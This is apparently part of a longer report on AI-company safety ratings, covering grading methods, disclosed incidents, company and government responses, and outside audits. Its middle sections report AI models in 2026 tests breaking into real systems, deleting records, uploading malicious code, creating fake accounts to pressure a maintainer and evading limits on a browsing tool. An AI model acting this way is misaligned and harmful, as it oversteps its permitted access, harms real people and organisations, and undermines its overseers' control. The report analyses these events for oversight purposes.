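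But FLI also gives some credit for openness. Its privacy indicator covers whether customers can run a company's best model on their own systems, where the developer doesn't see their data. Z.ai, which like Mistral releases its most capable model's weights, got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. If Mistral had also got a C-, its total would have risen from 0.33 to at most about 0.66, which is still an F. Mistral got another F for its safety framework because it hasn't published one, although it promised to at the AI Seoul Summit and could have done so while still releasing weights.

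Mistral's point about power is harder to dismiss, because the Future of Life Institute lists concentration of power among the real harms its benchmarks don't capture. If open models reduce that harm, Mistral gets little credit for it.

Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that the ratings left out some of its safety work. This is true of SaferAI, which deliberately ignores research and system cards because they don't commit a company to a continuing practice. FLI does count research and lets companies send in extra information. Google DeepMind answered FLI's survey for the July 2026 edition and still got a C, so missing information is unlikely to be the main reason for its grade.

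The Future of Life Institute has also considered whether one standard is fair to companies of different sizes. For the first edition, it considered adding a third of a point for companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models. It decided against this to keep the grading simple, and says the adjustment would not have changed the ranking.

### What the ratings missed in 2026

Several incidents involving Anthropic's models became public soon after FLI published its July grades. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

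In a fuller analysis that September, Anthropic described four incidents. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did. Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

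Anthropic routinely runs these tests before releasing a model. Opus 4.7 was already public when FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its attack almost certainly happened before then. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

A similar problem arose at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.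 AISI says nobody came to harm.

Then, in October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the earlier hacking incidents and says they had minimal effect.

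No indicator could have predicted these particular events, but at least three items in the ratings pointed to related weaknesses:

- FLI found no independent review of Anthropic's own safety tests. An outsider who examined the test setup might have noticed the internet connection, although the involvement of an outside partner didn't prevent the mistake.
- FLI's existential safety domain includes how a company monitors and controls its models during internal use, and Anthropic got a D+ in that domain. Better monitoring might have revealed the attacks months earlier.
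- SaferAI gave Anthropic 0% for looking for risks that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic later said it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

Other companies got low marks too. FLI found that almost none of the nine companies had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI also got a D+ for existential safety. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 10% or less for finding unknown types of risk. Anyone who took the low grades as a warning about the whole industry would have been less surprised by the incidents than someone who relied on Anthropic's first place. But when a rater gives low marks for so many practices, one of them will probably fit whatever goes wrong, so a warning is easy to find in hindsight.

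FLI's benchmarks were less helpful. They measure things like whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists manipulation, while these incidents involved a model that went too far in pursuing a task from its testers. FLI also tested Opus 4.7, not Mythos 5, which Anthropic found unusually reckless. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

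### Why reported incidents are hard to compare

A company that searches hard for incidents and publishes what it finds will seem worse than one that doesn't search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and missed some relevant ones. After finding the fourth incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. OpenAI has also disclosed attacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. If another company has reported nothing similar, its models may have behaved better, or it may not have searched.

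AISI's test allows a fairer comparison because one outside tester gave several models the same challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten runs and 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two actions. Anthropic says 43 of the runs used Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs, compared with about 1% for the other models.

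That is real evidence against Mythos 5, but it comes from one challenge with some safeguards off. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but they saw similar results in other companies' models.

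Under the Future of Life Institute's method, the same disclosure can lower one of a company's grades and raise another. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets. The institute lists this as a major incident under current harms and as an example of public reporting under information sharing. If reviewers treated the 2026 incidents the same way, lowering Anthropic's current harms grade from B- to C+ and raising its information sharing grade from B+ to A-, its total would stay the same because each change is worth 0.4 points in its domain.

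Disclosure also doesn't guarantee an accurate account. In July, Anthropic said the incidents in its own tests were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence to the contrary, and said it should have been more cautious about what they believed. A reviewer grading Anthropic in August would have relied on an explanation that the company soon revised. Anthropic also didn't name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check whether the effects were minimal.

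Outside investigators can reduce this problem. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, with wide access to its transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. FLI and SaferAI have no comparable access when they grade a company.

New laws may also make a company's silence more informative, but only about some incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. Both states define such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A company could probably have kept most of the 2026 incidents private without breaking either law.

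## Have the ratings changed what companies, buyers or governments do?

The ratings have probably made AI companies somewhat more open, but there is little sign that they have made companies more careful. More companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) survey, and more share their whistleblowing policies. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause while FLI was grading them. Laws in California and the European Union now put more pressure on companies' safety frameworks than the grades do.

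### How a grade could matter

A low grade might embarrass a company's leaders into fixing a problem. It could also hurt the company if researchers work elsewhere, customers choose a competitor, investors see more risk, or lawmakers use the grade to argue for new rules. Stelling and colleagues expect investors to use assessments to judge their exposure to AI risks, and firms that build on a model to use them to judge what liabilities they might inherit.

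It is hard to show that a grade caused a change, because companies also respond to competitors, accidents and new laws. The clearest evidence would be a company crediting a rating for a policy change, or a buyer requiring a minimum grade, but neither seems to have happened in public. No AI company appears to have used its grade in advertising either, including Anthropic, which has the best one.

### What companies have done

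FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". This is plausible, since somebody at each company has to gather answers to 35 questions and get them approved. But Tegmark has a stake in the Index's success, and his evidence was that more than half the companies had answered, when at first there had been little or no interest.

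The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists three companies that answered the survey in July 2025. The number later rose to five.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
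| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

The number of companies answering FLI's survey grew in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined, and has not grown since. In 2026 Meta answered for the first time, but xAI dropped out. The share of companies answering fell from 63% to 56% because FLI had added Mistral.

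Answering the survey is also weak evidence that a company takes safety seriously. xAI answered the first three surveys and still got a D in December 2025, while Anthropic came first in July 2025 without answering. Companies have a small incentive to answer anyway, because participation counts towards their grade for information sharing. They can stop cooperating at any time, as xAI did in 2026.

The ratings most likely had a real effect on whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (July 2025) found that OpenAI had published its full policy, but that only fragments of the policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were public. By July 2026 Anthropic had published its policy too, and Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Tegmark told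 Kulp in December 2025 that Google's openness about its policy was an example of progress.

FLI may have helped bring this about, but California's SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections, came into force in January 2026 and could also explain part of it. OpenAI published its policy before the survey results could have embarrassed it into doing so. The policies are also better than the companies' conduct. FLI reports that even the leading companies score at or near zero on how they investigate complaints and check that the system works. Its reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

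A company gives up little by publishing a policy, but a binding promise to pause could make it lose a lead over its competitors. Four companies weakened their pause pledges, and all four were among the five that answered the 2026 survey. Any effect the survey had on their internal discussions wasn't enough to make them keep those pledges.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since said they would support slowing or pausing development under certain conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company has promised to go first, so a company can express support for a pause without having to slow or stop its own work now.

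### Buyers, investors and recruits

The clearest advice to buyers comes from the trade publication eWeek, which told readers in August 2026 that the FLI Index was more useful for comparing how vendors are governed than for ranking their products. eWeek advised procurement teams to ask vendors for current test results, independent testing where available, incident-handling procedures, and explanations of any major changes to safety commitments.

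This is sensible advice, and the last item would give a buyer a reason to ask Anthropic about its pause pledge. But it is a journalist's suggestion, and no large customer is publicly known to have changed vendors or rewritten a contract because of a grade. A buyer who followed the advice would also rely mostly on the vendor's answers, since the grade doesn't show how a model will behave in the buyer's own systems.

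Some investors have pressed AI companies on safety by other means. *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal listed by the responsible-investment network PRI, asks Google's parent company to make oversight of AI a formal duty in its charter. The supporting argument is that good governance would make harm less likely and cheaper to put right. FLI's C- for Google DeepMind's governance would be relevant to such a proposal, though a shareholder can make the case without it.

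Investors in Anthropic have also had a prospectus to read since the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The State of AI points out that a prospectus describes what management believes could go wrong, and that the company is legally liable for what it says there. Neither a blog post nor an outside rating can offer investors this, although a prospectus doesn't compare a company with its competitors.

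There is more evidence that reputation attracts recruits. The State of AI describes a researcher named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. One person's account is little evidence about recruits in general, but it shows how a reputation can attract someone before they learn how the company works. A low absolute grade might have prepared him for what he found.

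### What governments have done

FLI has access to American lawmakers, whether or not they use its grades. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Tegmark was due to speak at a closed briefing for members of Congress in September 2026, alongside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Tegmark could have raised the Index there, but the summer's AI-driven cyberattacks had given lawmakers a more urgent reason to listen.

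The US government has also acted against a top-ranked company on grounds unrelated to its rank. Days after Anthropic publicly released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Officials were worried about what the models could do, and a company with good safety practices may still build a model that a government considers too dangerous to release.

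Laws on safety frameworks are closer to what the raters grade. Under SB 53, California can fine large developers that violate their own published frameworks, which must also cover the models they use internally. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can show it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

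California could fine a company that promises to have outsiders test every new model and then releases one without that testing, but the company would keep SaferAI's credit for the promise. If it had promised only to "consider" outside testing, it would get a lower mark but be harder to fine. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk in California by promising less, and a good rating is one of the few rewards for promising more. The EU's criteria also limit how little a company can promise, because its framework has to meet them.

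The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum, $1 million per violation, is half a percent of what Anthropic's abandoned Pentagon contract could have been worth. A public finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than a fine.

Raters may not be grading the document that has legal force. In its RSP, Anthropic says it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP might not violate SB 53. In Europe, a signatory gives its framework to the AI Office, so officials may see details that outside raters never see.

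FLI's own account suggests that the law has done more than the grades to improve companies' frameworks. FLI says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Its grading sheets now refer to these laws too, so the laws' influence on the Index is easier to find than any influence the Index has had on legislation.

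### What happened in other rated industries

Polluting companies have improved in response to ratings. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies whose environmental records an agency had rated, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or likely to benefit them.

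The agency had decided to rate many more companies, for reasons unrelated to any one company's behavior, so Chatterji and Toffel could compare newly rated companies with others. Companies with poor ratings went on to improve more than the rest. Comparing only emissions before and after a poor rating could have been misleading, because a company often does better after an unusually bad year anyway.

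A later study by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley similarly found that poorly rated companies tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. As Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* explains, they tracked how many pounds of toxic emissions companies released each year and compared companies that the agency began rating between 2001 and 2004 with companies that stayed unrated.

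The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, in research published in 2007, interviewed staff at American law schools about the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. They found that schools worked on the parts of the ranking they could most easily control, which could raise their rank without improving their teaching. Many set targets for applicants' test scores and grades. Some moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking didn't count, or gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.

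If AI companies were responding like the polluters, those with poor grades should be catching up. Between December 2025 and July 2026, FLI regraded five companies outside the top three, and only Meta improved, from a D to a D+. xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, and Z.ai from a D to a D-. Alibaba Cloud, which FLI first graded in December, stayed at a D- and still hadn't published a safety framework. But seven months is a short time, and the December panel seems to have been more generous than July's.

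The research on polluters also had a better measure of success, because it tracked pounds of toxic waste, which don't depend on the rating agency's opinion of the company. For AI companies, the usual evidence of improvement is a better grade from the same rater.

Like the law schools, AI companies can improve their grades in easy ways, such as answering a survey or publishing a policy. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose even after it dropped its pause pledge. But there is no evidence that Anthropic rewrote the policy to please raters, who criticised the change. Law schools had a strong reason to manage their rank because applicants used it to choose between them. AI companies have less reason to game their grades while few customers and recruits seem to act on them.

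So far, AI companies have mostly made the low-cost improvements that Chatterji and Toffel would expect, but there has been no measurable fall in harm like the one that followed poor ratings among polluters. Stronger pressure from buyers might produce more real improvement, but it would also give companies more reason to game the ratings.

### Audits with inside access

The main alternative to grading companies from outside is to let independent experts examine internal records and question staff. In its *AI Safety Index 2024*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for outsiders to check every company's risk assessments and whether it follows its own framework. Nineteen months later, FLI found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

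Several arrangements now exist or are planned, but they cover different things.

| Arrangement | What outsiders check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance review under Anthropic's RSP | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | About once a year |
| External review under Anthropic's RSP | The evidence and reasoning in a risk report | In limited cases, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
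| METR's investigation of Anthropic | Four incidents in which its models attacked real systems | Once, by agreement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether large developers comply with the state's rules on frameworks | Every year from 2028 |

The external review in the RSP comes closest to checking whether Anthropic's models are safe. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report describes the dangers from its models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The public version leaves out sensitive details. External reviewers receive a version that omits only what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require.

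The reviewers say whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the reasoning holds up, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge whether Anthropic had good reason to leave material out of the public version. They must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

External review would address a serious weakness in the ratings. FLI can report that Anthropic concluded a model was safe enough, but an external reviewer could check the evidence for that conclusion and say if it was wrong.

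Anthropic also sets fairly strict rules on who can do the reviews. A reviewing organisation, its reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The organisation's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The rules don't forbid Anthropic from paying for the review, so a firm that hoped for repeat business might still be lenient.

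Timing is a bigger weakness, because the company may have acted on the risk report before reviewers' criticism arrives. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it up to a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their criticism could arrive 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

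Even a damning review wouldn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. A review can embarrass the company, as a rating can, but it is based on much better evidence.

Audits would not replace ratings entirely. If each company hired its own auditor and chose what to have checked, buyers would have trouble comparing the results. Raters could compare them, and could grade companies more reliably using audited facts instead of the companies' own accounts.

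Some proposals would let outsiders stop a release. Tegmark told Kulp he wants an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, so that companies would have to convince experts a model was safe before selling it. Anthropic's RSP recommends something similar in principle, with third parties deciding which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It says national regulation could do this, and that in the meantime auditors and standards bodies could enforce high standards through voluntary schemes. But a company could leave a voluntary scheme when it disliked the verdict, as xAI did with FLI's survey.
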